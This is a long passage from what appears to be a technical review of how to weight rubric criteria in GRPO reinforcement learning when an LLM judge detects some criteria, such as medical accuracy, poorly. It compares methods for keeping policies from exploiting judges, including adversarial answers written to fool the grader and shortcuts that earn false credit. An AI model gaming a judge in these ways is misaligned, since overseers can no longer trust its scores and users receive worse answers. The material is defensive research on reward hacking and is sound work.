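|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| Effective weight | 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Advantage gap | 1.29 / 0.29 | 1.76 / 0.09 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Satisfied after the same number of steps | 90% / 67% | 94% / 57% | 71% / 71% |

The bottom row comes from applying Rad and colleagues' equation to each criterion, assuming, as before, that both are equally easy to change. Both start at 50%, and the runs are compared at the step where format reaches 90% under equal weights.

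Weighting criteria in proportion to the judge's reliability makes the imbalance worse. Inverse weights remove it, but mainly by limiting format. Accuracy ends 4 points higher than with equal weights, and format ends 19 points lower. No choice of weights could raise accuracy much further. Even if accuracy were the only criterion, its advantage gap would be only 0.41, which is its $J$ of 0.20 divided by the verdicts' standard deviation of 0.49. With a perfect judge and equal weights, both criteria would reach about 93% in the same number of steps.

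Inverse weighting also makes the reward much noisier. The judge's mistakes account for 92% of the reward's variance, compared with 57% under equal weights and 22% under proportional ones. In 15% of comparisons, up from 2%, an answer that is both neat and accurate gets a lower reward than one that is neither. Such mistakes average out in the very large groups the equation assumes, but GRPO usually uses eight or sixteen answers per prompt, so real training would probably go worse than the table suggests.

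### When the better measurement deserves more trust

Proportional weighting is sound statistics if all the criteria measure the same thing. Yazdani and colleagues treat every criterion as evidence about one overall quality, $z$. They prove that, in their model, a weighted sum best separates answers of slightly different quality when

$$w_j \propto \frac{dP_j/dz}{P_j(1-P_j)}$$

where $P_j$ is the probability of passing criterion $j$. The numerator is how quickly that probability rises with quality, and the denominator is the variance of the verdict. A criterion whose verdicts barely follow quality gets little weight.

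Whether this is right for the insulin answers depends on why the developer wants each criterion. If format and accuracy were only signs of one underlying quality, a good measurement of format could largely stand in for a poor measurement of accuracy. But patients need accurate advice whatever its format, so measuring format can't replace measuring accuracy. The economic argument for paying less for badly measured tasks doesn't apply either, because it depends on the worker bearing risk, and a language model bears none.

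Another problem is that the weights come from the judge's own verdicts, so they reflect how well a criterion agrees with the rest of the rubric, not with the truth. If the rubric mostly rewards added content, a criterion that penalises false statements could look uninformative even under a perfect judge, because the answers that satisfy it are not the ones that satisfy the other criteria.

Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with their method than with ordinary GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 0.1 points more, and Qwen3.5-2B 0.2 points fewer. The method improved results on hard criteria, so there is no sign that it made training neglect them more. But a criterion that is hard for the policy can be easy for the judge, and the researchers did not compare the judge's verdicts on each criterion with human labels.

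They did test known errors, by corrupting the verdicts on fixed answers and checking how closely the resulting advantages matched the originals. When the errors affected only some criteria, their method came 1.3 to 5.1 points closer than a plain count of satisfied criteria. Proportional weighting should have this effect, since it gives less weight to the corrupted criteria. But the improvement is in the total, which can still contain almost no information about accuracy.

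### Giving every criterion the same gain

A simple method related to inverse weighting uses only how much the scores vary. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO favours rewards with high variance, and it rescales the rewards so that each has equal influence. Like the separate normalisation in GDPO, this would change almost nothing in the worked example, because it ignores how much of the variance is error.

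A correction based on error rates goes further. If a yes-or-no judge has a false positive rate of $\rho^+$ and gives the verdict $\tilde r$, then

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

equals the true verdict on average. The price is noise. For accuracy in the example, $\hat r$ has a variance of 6, which is 24 times that of a perfect verdict, so it takes 24 times as many answers to estimate average accuracy equally well. Gupta and Joshi also point out that GRPO's normalisation would cancel such a correction unless the developer applies it afterwards. That holds for a single criterion. With several, dividing each score by its own $J$ changes their ratios, and the change survives normalisation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains from correcting estimated error rates of up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code, but those tasks had one criterion each, so the result says nothing about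 balance.

Fan and colleagues tested equal gains on rubrics with many criteria. They took the judge's log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as the raw score, then used the true labels to shift and scale the scores on each criterion so that answers that failed it averaged 0 and answers that satisfied it averaged 1. The table shows how often the total reward ranked a whole group of answers correctly, that is, by the number of criteria each answer truly satisfied. The researchers built the RubricHub-6 set themselves, with six answers and 16 criteria per prompt and labels from model-based review.

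| Judge | Dataset | Raw scores, before → after | Yes-or-no verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.3% → 70.3% | 31.4% → 30.7% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.9% → 12.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.9% → 79.1% | 62.8% → 62.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 37.0% → 22.0% | 17.2% → 17.9% |

Equal gains worsened the rankings from raw scores in all four cases, even with true labels, which a developer rarely has during training. Rankings from yes-or-no verdicts hardly changed.

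To explain the drop, Fan and colleagues split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts, $R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$. With equal weights on $K$ criteria, these are

$$B_{ij} = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} \qquad G_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

$S_i$ is the number of criteria that answer $i$ satisfies, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. $B$ is the lead that the better answer would have if every criterion had the average gain. $G$ adjusts that lead according to whether the answers differ on criteria with high or low gains. $E$ collects the judge's errors.

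Suppose two insulin answers are equally neat but only one is accurate. The average gain is 0.55, so $B$ is 0.275. Accuracy's gain is 0.35 below the average, so $G$ is −0.175 and the accurate answer leads by only 0.10. If the answers differ only in format, $G$ is +0.175 and the neater one leads by 0.45.

Equal gains set $G$ to zero and give either answer a lead of 0.50, but they also increase the typical effect of the judge's accuracy error on an answer's reward from 0.24 to 1.2. Accuracy is no easier to detect, because its lead and its error have both grown fivefold. Format is harder to detect, because its lead of 0.50 must now be detected despite an error of 1.2 from accuracy.

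The test probably exaggerates the damage. The gains were estimated from such small groups of answers that some must have come out close to zero by chance, and dividing by them produces very large scores. The test also measures only how totals are ranked. Inverse weighting is meant to produce a more balanced policy, but this experiment did not include training a policy on the equalised scores.

### Limiting what one score can do

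Fan and colleagues propose capping extreme scores without equalising the gains. For each prompt, their method pools the scores of all answers on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves scores closest to their cluster's median. The two medians become bounds, and any score outside them moves to the nearer bound. This prevents one extreme score from outweighing modest differences on several other criteria. The method needs no labels and recalculates the bounds for every group, so they adjust as the policy changes.

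Clipping raised the share of fully correct rankings from 37.0% to 42.1% for Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6, and by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points in the other three cases. It corrected 74 pairs of answers, and in 58 of them the unequal gains had worked against the better answer. A better judge helped much more. With raw scores, replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised the share from 75.3% to 84.9% on PointRubric and from 14.9% to 37.0% on RubricHub-6.

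The effect in training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and three runs per method. The average score on WritingBench, a separate writing test, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores, to 48.5 with the judge's probabilities and to 52.2 with clipping. But the researchers did not report progress on individual criteria, so this large gain could have come from the criteria the judge already detected well. Clipping would also not help in the worked example, because yes-or-no verdicts have no extreme scores to cap.

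### Letting labelled examples set the weights

A developer with enough labels can learn the weights instead of choosing between $J$ and $1/J$. Fan and colleagues compared equal weights with PointRubric's official weights (3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones) and with weights from a small network trained on true rankings. The official weights did worse than equal ones in four of ten settings and no better in two, even though the official weights defined the correct ranking. Most of the differences were under one percentage point, but the result fits the idea that a weight no longer has its intended effect once the judge's gain multiplies it. The learned weights beat equal ones in nine of ten settings. With clipped scores, they added 1.4 points for Mistral-7B and 1.9 for Qwen3.6-27B.

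Programming tasks can easily supply such labels. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to predict from a coding agent's unfinished attempt whether it would succeed. Replacing weights chosen by a model with weights fitted to actual test results raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 held-out pairs.

Adjusting the weights without labels seems to help less. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared weights that the judge chose for each task with one fixed set. Safety differed by at most 3.0 points across three models, in favour of the fixed weights.

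However, learned weights depend on what the labels measure. If the label is whether the code passes its tests, a criterion such as readability can get almost no weight even when the judge detects it perfectly.

### Weighting judges by their confidence

*Judging the Judges* applies the idea to judges instead of criteria. In its method, RaRE, two models each read the whole rubric and rate an answer from 1 to 5. RaRE takes the probabilities that each model assigns to the five ratings, calculates their mean and variance, and averages the two means using the weights

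$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}$$

A judge that puts all its probability on a 4 gets a weight of 1. One that is evenly split between 2 and 4 has a variance of 1 and gets a weight of 0.5. RaRE also sets an answer's advantage to zero if the two ratings differ by more than a fixed share of the scale (30% in the medical runs).

The table shows HealthBench scores for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on medical rubrics.

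| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| One judge, worst to best of five | 0.296–0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, plain average | 0.307 |
| Same pair, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Same pair, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

With confidence weighting alone, the pair of judges did worse than either judge had done individually (0.338 and 0.339). The pair beat the best single judge only when the disputed answers were removed. Removing them was not enough by itself, since the same pair scored 0.295 when it gave whole-number ratings. Averaging over probabilities both weights the ratings by confidence and makes them finer, so the confidence weights may have contributed little to the improvement.

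These differences may also be partly due to chance. In a smaller test with DeepSeek and Gemini, the score was 0.314 when RaRE dropped no answers, 0.273 when it dropped 2%, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. Dropping answers is unlikely to cause such an irregular pattern, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs, and the HealthBench confidence intervals don't account for that variation. On GPQA Diamond, where the researchers averaged five runs, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

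The weak result for confidence weighting is unsurprising because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes model judges as systematically overconfident, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines the same problem in 14 models. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's confidence with the actual results for 490 pairs of answers. In one group of pairs, the judge's token probabilities gave the first answer an average 3% chance of winning, but it won 31% of the time. Overall, these probabilities were off by an average of 0.27, while probabilities the judge stated explicitly were off by 0.12. RaRE also uses token probabilities, although for ratings rather than comparisons.

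On neglected criteria, a judge's confident mistakes are the most dangerous. A judge that has the wrong idea about storing insulin may confidently pass a false sentence, and confidence weighting gives that verdict full weight. Dropping answers on which two judges disagree helps if the second judge knows better, but not if both make the same mistake. *Judging the Judges* acknowledges that dropping these answers may also discard cases in which one judge has correctly spotted a danger.

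### The cost of keeping the weights up to date

To measure $J$, a developer needs answers whose true verdicts are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from a set of answers marked by both people and the judge. The set has to be large. With 50 accurate and 50 inaccurate insulin answers, the 95% confidence interval around a $J$ of 0.20 runs from about 0.01 to 0.39, so the inverse weight could be off by a large factor. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 1,400 answers. Rubrics often have different criteria for every prompt, so a developer would have to pool similar criteria and hope that the judge detects them equally well.

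The estimate also goes out of date because $J$ on accuracy tends to fall during training, and neither form of weighting handles this well. Proportional weights reduce the points for accuracy just when its remaining errors are hardest to find.

Inverse weights do the opposite. Suppose the judge now passes 70% of accurate answers and 65% of inaccurate ones, so $J$ is 0.05. If half the answers satisfy each criterion, recalculated inverse weights would give accuracy 95% of the points, and the advantage gap on each criterion would be about 0.11. The policy would then hardly learn format, although the judge detects it almost perfectly. If the developer kept the old inverse weights, format would again have four times the effective weight of accuracy.

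Some methods can be updated without new human labels. Yazdani and colleagues re-estimate their parameters from the latest verdicts, which raised the average score by 0.5 points compared with fixing the parameters before training. To estimate how many rejections are false, and correct for them, Gupta and Joshi send about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker. In one test where formatting caused false rejections, the correction reached 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. But they also find that rubric judges mostly err by accepting too much, and a sample of rejected answers can't reveal false acceptances.

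### What no weight can repair

If $J$ is zero, no weight can create a training signal. The inverse formula then divides by zero or, if a small sample gives an estimate of 0.02, assigns nearly all the points to a criterion whose scores are noise. If $J$ is below zero, training makes the model worse on that criterion, and a larger weight speeds this up.

Systematic bias is harder to notice because $J$ can look normal. In the earlier example, the judge is ten percentage points more likely to pass neat answers on accuracy. With inverse weights, which should make format and accuracy count equally, a neat layout earns 0.16 through the format criterion and 0.08 through accuracy, about 0.25 in total, while being accurate earns 0.16. A third of the reward for layout comes through the accuracy criterion, whose weight the developer raised to protect accuracy.

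When Yazdani and colleagues made the simulated judge lenient towards long answers, their method recovered the original advantages less well than simply counting the satisfied criteria. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes, and the correction failed even when it used the true error rates. They found no studies testing such corrections against false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger.

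### Is reliability the right quantity to weight by?

Both forms of weighting assume that more accurate verdicts are more useful for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* by changing how a judge gives its verdicts. They trained two small policies on medical and science rubrics, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models.

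In one comparison, the judge either answered yes or no on each criterion or gave a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 cases, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Yet in all four settings, GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than its yes-or-no answers did. Most of the policy improvements were small, for example from 0.158 to 0.164 on HealthBench.

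Ties are a likely explanation, because yes-or-no verdicts often gave several answers in a group the same total, and GRPO can't learn which of two tied answers is better. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. Repeated calls also agreed more often when the judge gave ratings, in seven of the eight settings, so consistency was a better guide to usefulness here than accuracy was.

The judge's accuracy still matters. When the judge marked all criteria in one call instead of separately, its accuracy fell in 7 of 8 settings, and the policy did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B also became more lenient when it marked the criteria together, especially on those in the early and middle parts of the rubric. A criterion's reliability weight could therefore depend on its place in the rubric.

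## What else can protect the criteria a judge sees poorly?

Reweighting can't add information that the judge's verdicts lack. A developer can instead help the judge detect more, combine its verdicts differently, vary which criteria count at each step, or train less hard against the score. Researchers have tested most of these ideas in training, but they usually measured overall quality, not progress on the criteria the judge has most trouble detecting.

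### Leaving less to the judge

One way to improve detection is to use a judge only for criteria that no more dependable method can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on questions about images. In its method, RLR³, a language model copies a value such as a time or a number out of the answer, and a fixed program compares it with the correct one. The same language model judges the criteria that no program can check, using a reference text. Programs could check 61% of the criteria in the training data.

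The model never receives the image, and it extracts a value from the answer without being given the correct one. Otherwise it might report the correct value even if the answer never gave it. To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues wrote several kinds of bad answers, 250 of each kind. The table shows how often different set-ups gave these answers undeserved credit.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the model |
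|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Model also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Model also sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly differs, so a developer who measured only that would see no reason to prefer RLR³. The differences appear on the kinds of answers that a policy might learn to write. Even with RLR³, answers written to fool the model got undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria that a program checked, compared with 13.7% of those that the model judged. A program can give undeserved credit if the value it receives is wrong.

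Yu and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets. Its average on 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward depended only on the final answer. They chose each run's best checkpoint using those same benchmarks. RLR³ also changes how the criteria combine, so better checking may not explain the whole gain. The main extra work was training the judge on labels from several frontier models, which raised the share of criteria it handled correctly from 71.7% to 95.0%.

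For the insulin question, a program could check the storage temperature an answer gives, but not whether the rest of the answer is true. To check the rest, a judge needs something to compare it with. *Rubric-Grounded RL* gives the judge a source passage that the policy never sees. This doesn't conflict with RLR³, which hides the correct values from a model that only copies out the answer's values and so doesn't need to know whether they are right.

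*MetaRubric* uses multiple-choice questions to check for specific facts. A reader model should be able to pick the right option from a response that states the facts, but not from the question alone. For example, a response that only says to store insulin carefully would not help the reader model choose between four storage instructions.

Better checking costs more per verdict, but a developer may not need every verdict. Yazdani and colleagues judged only half of the criteria, choosing those their model predicted would be most informative. Their results were within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO, which judged all of them. The savings could pay for a better judge. However, their model estimates how informative a criterion is from the judge's own verdicts, so it might skip criteria the judge detects poorly.

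### Making the criteria easier to judge

The same judge can mark answers better when a criterion is clearer. *RuACT* looks for criteria that every answer in a group passes and has a model propose narrower ones. For example, "mentions low blood sugar" might become "names two early symptoms" and "says to take fast-acting sugar". It keeps up to three proposals that some answers pass and others fail, and divides the original criterion's weight among that criterion and the proposals. This could help when a criterion is too broad, but it could also keep a proposal that the judge marks almost at random, because some answers would pass and others would fail.

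*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that criteria should be split into the smallest meaningful units but no further, because further splitting degrades the training signal. It also warns about criteria that take a request too literally. For example, if someone asks for help to "improve my Spanish", they may reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Its rubric writers therefore read several answers and restate what the user wants before they write criteria.

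Another approach is to look for loopholes in the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a bad answer that passes every criterion. In separate steps, it then confirms that the fault is real and serious, and revises the rubric until the answer loses points. In one example, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, and the revised rubric deducted points for the mistake.

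The process runs for up to seven rounds per prompt and stops after three without a revision. Across nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written in a single attempt favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the revised ones. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method addresses both vague criteria and missing ones. But the same model wrote the bad answers, confirmed the faults and repaired the rubrics, so a false statement about insulin that the model treats as true would go undetected in every round.

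*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has the judge compare answers on one criterion at a time. It argues informally that an overall comparison on $K$ equally weighted criteria shrinks the signal about each one to a fraction of order $1/K^2$, or about 1/49 for seven criteria. The reward is the share of comparisons an answer wins, so a judge that would pass every answer can still provide a signal if it ranks them correctly. Comparing every pair among sixteen answers takes 120 judgments per criterion, instead of sixteen when each answer is graded separately.

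### Criteria that must hold together

A plain sum lets an answer make up for a serious omission with points from other criteria. Suppose a rubric has three criteria about low blood sugar (how to recognise it, how to treat it and when to get help) and three about injections, all with equal weight. Under an all-must-hold rule, an answer gets a group's points only if it meets all three criteria in that group. The last two rows assume that the judge checks each criterion separately, passing 90% of those that are met and 10% of those that are not.

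| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar | 2 of 3 (omits treatment) | 3 of 3 |
| Injections | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Plain sum, perfect judge | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All must hold, perfect judge | 0 | 0.50 |
| Plain sum, noisy judge (average) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| All must hold, noisy judge (average) | 0.08 | 0.37 |

A scores higher under the plain sum, and B scores higher under the strict rule because it covers low blood sugar fully. But with the noisy judge, B gets nothing 27% of the time, because a single false rejection cancels the whole group. With ten criteria in a group, an answer that meets them all would get credit only 35% of the time. If the judge were as poor as the accuracy judge in the worked example, an answer that meets all three criteria in a group would pass 34% of the time, and one that misses a single criterion would pass 25% of the time.

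The strict rule doesn't make poorly detected criteria easier to detect either. If answers in the worked example must satisfy both format and accuracy, the advantage gap is 1.18 for format and 0.22 for accuracy, compared with 1.29 and 0.29 under the plain sum. Once every answer is neat, accuracy's gap is 0.38, almost the same as the 0.37 under the sum. The rule prevents a neat layout from compensating for a false statement only when the judge notices that the statement is false.

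*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this kind of grouping in training. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups. It rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause that cancels the group's credit for a failure such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, so errors on separate criteria don't multiply as they do in the example above.

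The table shows appropriateness (on the physicians' criteria not used in training) and coverage for Qwen3-4B in medicine, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
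| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the original criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well as the strict rule, so strictness doesn't seem to be what helped. Under all three rewards, no criterion earns points by itself. Strictness can also leave the policy with less to learn from. With a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers got identical rewards, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, tried an even stricter reward that required a perfect score, and their policies barely changed.

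ProRubric also leaves much of the problem unsolved. Appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's, and answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. In science, the plain sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, but grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2, possibly because the judge struggled to check several demanding criteria at once. A model writes the groups once per prompt before training. The study did not measure the judge's cost during training.

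### Credit that depends on a prerequisite

Some criteria matter only if another one holds. Advice on treating low blood sugar is worth less if the answer describes the condition wrongly. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR that reduces the credit in such cases. A model links the criteria before training, and GEAR then adjusts the judge's score $p_i$ for each one:

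$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

$\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of prerequisites for criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains for $i$ when prerequisite $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when $i$ applies only if $j$ holds. Suppose the judge gives the treatment advice 0.9 and the description of the condition 0.25. If the description is a strong prerequisite for the advice, the advice's score falls to 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.36.

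Lv and colleagues trained two models with three runs per method. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule, which withholds all credit, did worse than ignoring the links. Lv and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors made the rule discard credit that answers deserved. In human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the deserved credit, while the strict rule kept 23%.

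Rewording the criteria may achieve more than half of GEAR's improvement without its formula. When the researchers wrote each prerequisite into the wording of the dependent criterion and kept the plain sum, the average across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. GEAR's calculation adds only about 4 milliseconds per answer. Most of the extra work is finding the links between criteria. In a sample of 180 links, 92% were valid, but the researchers did not measure how many were missing.

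GEAR also depends on how well the judge can tell whether an answer meets the prerequisite. Suppose accuracy were a strong prerequisite for another criterion. With the judge in the worked example, accurate answers would keep 76% of their credit for that criterion on average, and inaccurate answers would keep 60%, which is only about a fifth less.

### Hiding criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

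The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to test prompts that had different rubrics. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with one run per row. False credit is the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected. POW3R is a reweighting method discussed below.

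| Subject | Reward | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 | False credit, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About half of the criteria hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Medicine | POW3R | 31.0 | 27.0 | 42.2% |
| Science | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About half of the criteria hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria mostly slowed the decline in scores after their peak. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none. Hiding similar criteria together improved scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two subjects and three model sizes. This is because if a rubric has three criteria about layout and they aren't hidden together, one will usually remain to reward a neat answer.

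Random hiding shouldn't change the balance between well and poorly detected criteria very much. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, random hiding shrinks every criterion's contribution equally on average. If each step in the worked example used either format or accuracy at random, the average advantage gaps would be 0.90 for format and 0.20 for accuracy, so the format gap would still be 4.4 times as large. Yang and colleagues suspect that the added randomness mainly slows the learning of shortcuts that depend on one criterion, but they treat this as an intuition.

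Some results suggest that hiding half of the criteria gives demanding ones better protection. In the larger model's medical answers, the pass rate for attention to the user's context was 44.0% with half of the criteria hidden and 31.3% with the full rubric, while the pass rate for communication hardly differed. But with half hidden, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate was 3.2 points higher for communication and only 0.5 points higher for attention to context. The researchers did not measure how well the training judge detected either criterion.

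### Emphasising criteria that separate the answers

POW3R, the method that Tyagi and colleagues propose, does almost the opposite of random hiding. It gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. It multiplies a criterion's weight by a factor that moves gradually towards

$$\hat\alpha_k = \text{clip}\big(0.5 + 0.5\, g_k/\bar g,\; 0.67,\; 1.5\big)$$

Here $g_k$ is approximately the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts on criterion $k$, and $\bar g$ is the weighted average of $g$ over the criteria in the same category. The clip keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5. Each category's total weight stays the same.

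In principle, this could either favour well-detected criteria or mistake the judge's errors for real differences. Three versions of the insulin example show that both can happen, if format and accuracy start with equal weight in one category:

- In the original example, the verdicts on both criteria vary about equally, so POW3R changes almost nothing.
- If the judge is lenient and passes 94% of answers on accuracy, those verdicts vary little, and accuracy's share of the weight falls from 50% to 41%.
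- If the judge passes half of all answers on accuracy at random, and perfectly detects a format that 90% of answers have, accuracy's share rises to 56% although its verdicts are pure noise.

Keeping format and accuracy in separate categories would stop weight from moving between them. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in the judge affects where POW3R moves weight.

In its own tests, POW3R beat the plain sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points across three models on HealthBench and three on image questions, with three runs per model. Part of this gain came from giving every category equal weight, and POW3R beat that simpler change by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Truthfulness also improved in the image run with results broken down by category. POW3R adds little computation because it reuses the existing verdicts.

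In the test by Yang and colleagues, however, POW3R ended below the full rubric. They suggest that it may concentrate training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. Tyagi was an author of both studies, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The later test used a different version of POW3R, in which the rubrics had no categories and the weights changed immediately instead of gradually. It also used a stronger judge from a different company, while the original study used two OpenAI models for training and evaluation. Because the later test was a single run, it is more a warning about using POW3R with a weak judge than a refutation of the method.

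### Stopping early and rewarding less

The dropout experiment also suggests that stopping at the right time can matter more than hiding criteria. In science, the best score with the full rubric was 67.5, ten points above the late average with half the criteria hidden. That gap somewhat overstates the benefit, because the highest of about thirty noisy scores is partly luck, so a developer should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another.

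Early stopping needs an independent measure because the training judge's scores kept rising. The stronger judge scored answers to 1,000 medical prompts every 20 steps, which came to 30,000 answers over 600 steps, at about twenty times the training judge's price per token. The measure should also include a separate accuracy score, because an overall score can keep rising while accuracy falls.

Sometimes the damage comes too early for this to help. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell 20 points within 50 steps under the plain sum, to 35.9, while under ProRubric it was still at 50.3. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also protected appropriateness, but only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

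Another way to reduce the pressure is to give less weight to criteria that the policy already meets. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents, shows that weighting each criterion by the share of answers that fail it shifts the training signal towards unmet requirements. Focal Reward uses a similar rule, and both can set the wrong weights when the judge is lenient. The economic argument, by contrast, supports lowering the weight of a visible criterion when it competes with a poorly detected one, whether or not the policy already meets the visible criterion. None of the training studies discussed so far set weights by measuring that competition.

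### Penalties and expert checks

Penalties for errors work when the judge can recognise the error. In tests on fixed answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a needless high-risk medical test raised the plain-sum reward by 0.3 points and lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8. In training, appropriateness rose from 34.5 to 36.8 with the failure clauses, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

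Accuracy is harder to protect this way. The judge in the worked example fails 50% of inaccurate answers and 30% of accurate ones. A 10-point deduction for failing would therefore lower the scores of inaccurate answers by 5 points on average and those of accurate answers by 3. The deduction has the same effect as giving accuracy more weight and adds the same kind of noise.

An expert could instead check a random sample of answers. If experts check a share $p$ of them, a developer can correct the judge's verdict $D$ with the expert's verdict $Y$:

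$$\hat r = D + \frac{I}{p}\,(Y-D)$$

$I$ is 1 if an expert checked the answer and 0 otherwise. If the experts are right, this reward equals the true verdict on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes. This holds even if the policy learns to exploit the judge, so outdated error rates are not a problem.

But checking few answers makes the reward very noisy. With the judge from the worked example, if half the answers are accurate, checking 5% of them gives the reward about 31 times the variance of a perfect verdict, and checking 10% gives it about 15 times. Yazdani and colleagues used 256 answers per training step, so checking 5% would take about 7,700 expert readings over 600 steps.

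Using experts only to decide when to stop training would be cheaper. If they read 200 answers at each of ten checkpoints and about 60% were accurate, each estimate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. They could then detect a large fall in accuracy, but not a small one. In the closest test so far, by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge was a model and its scores did not affect the training. None of the studies discussed so far trained a policy with random checks by human experts, so the case for such checks still rests on reasoning alone.
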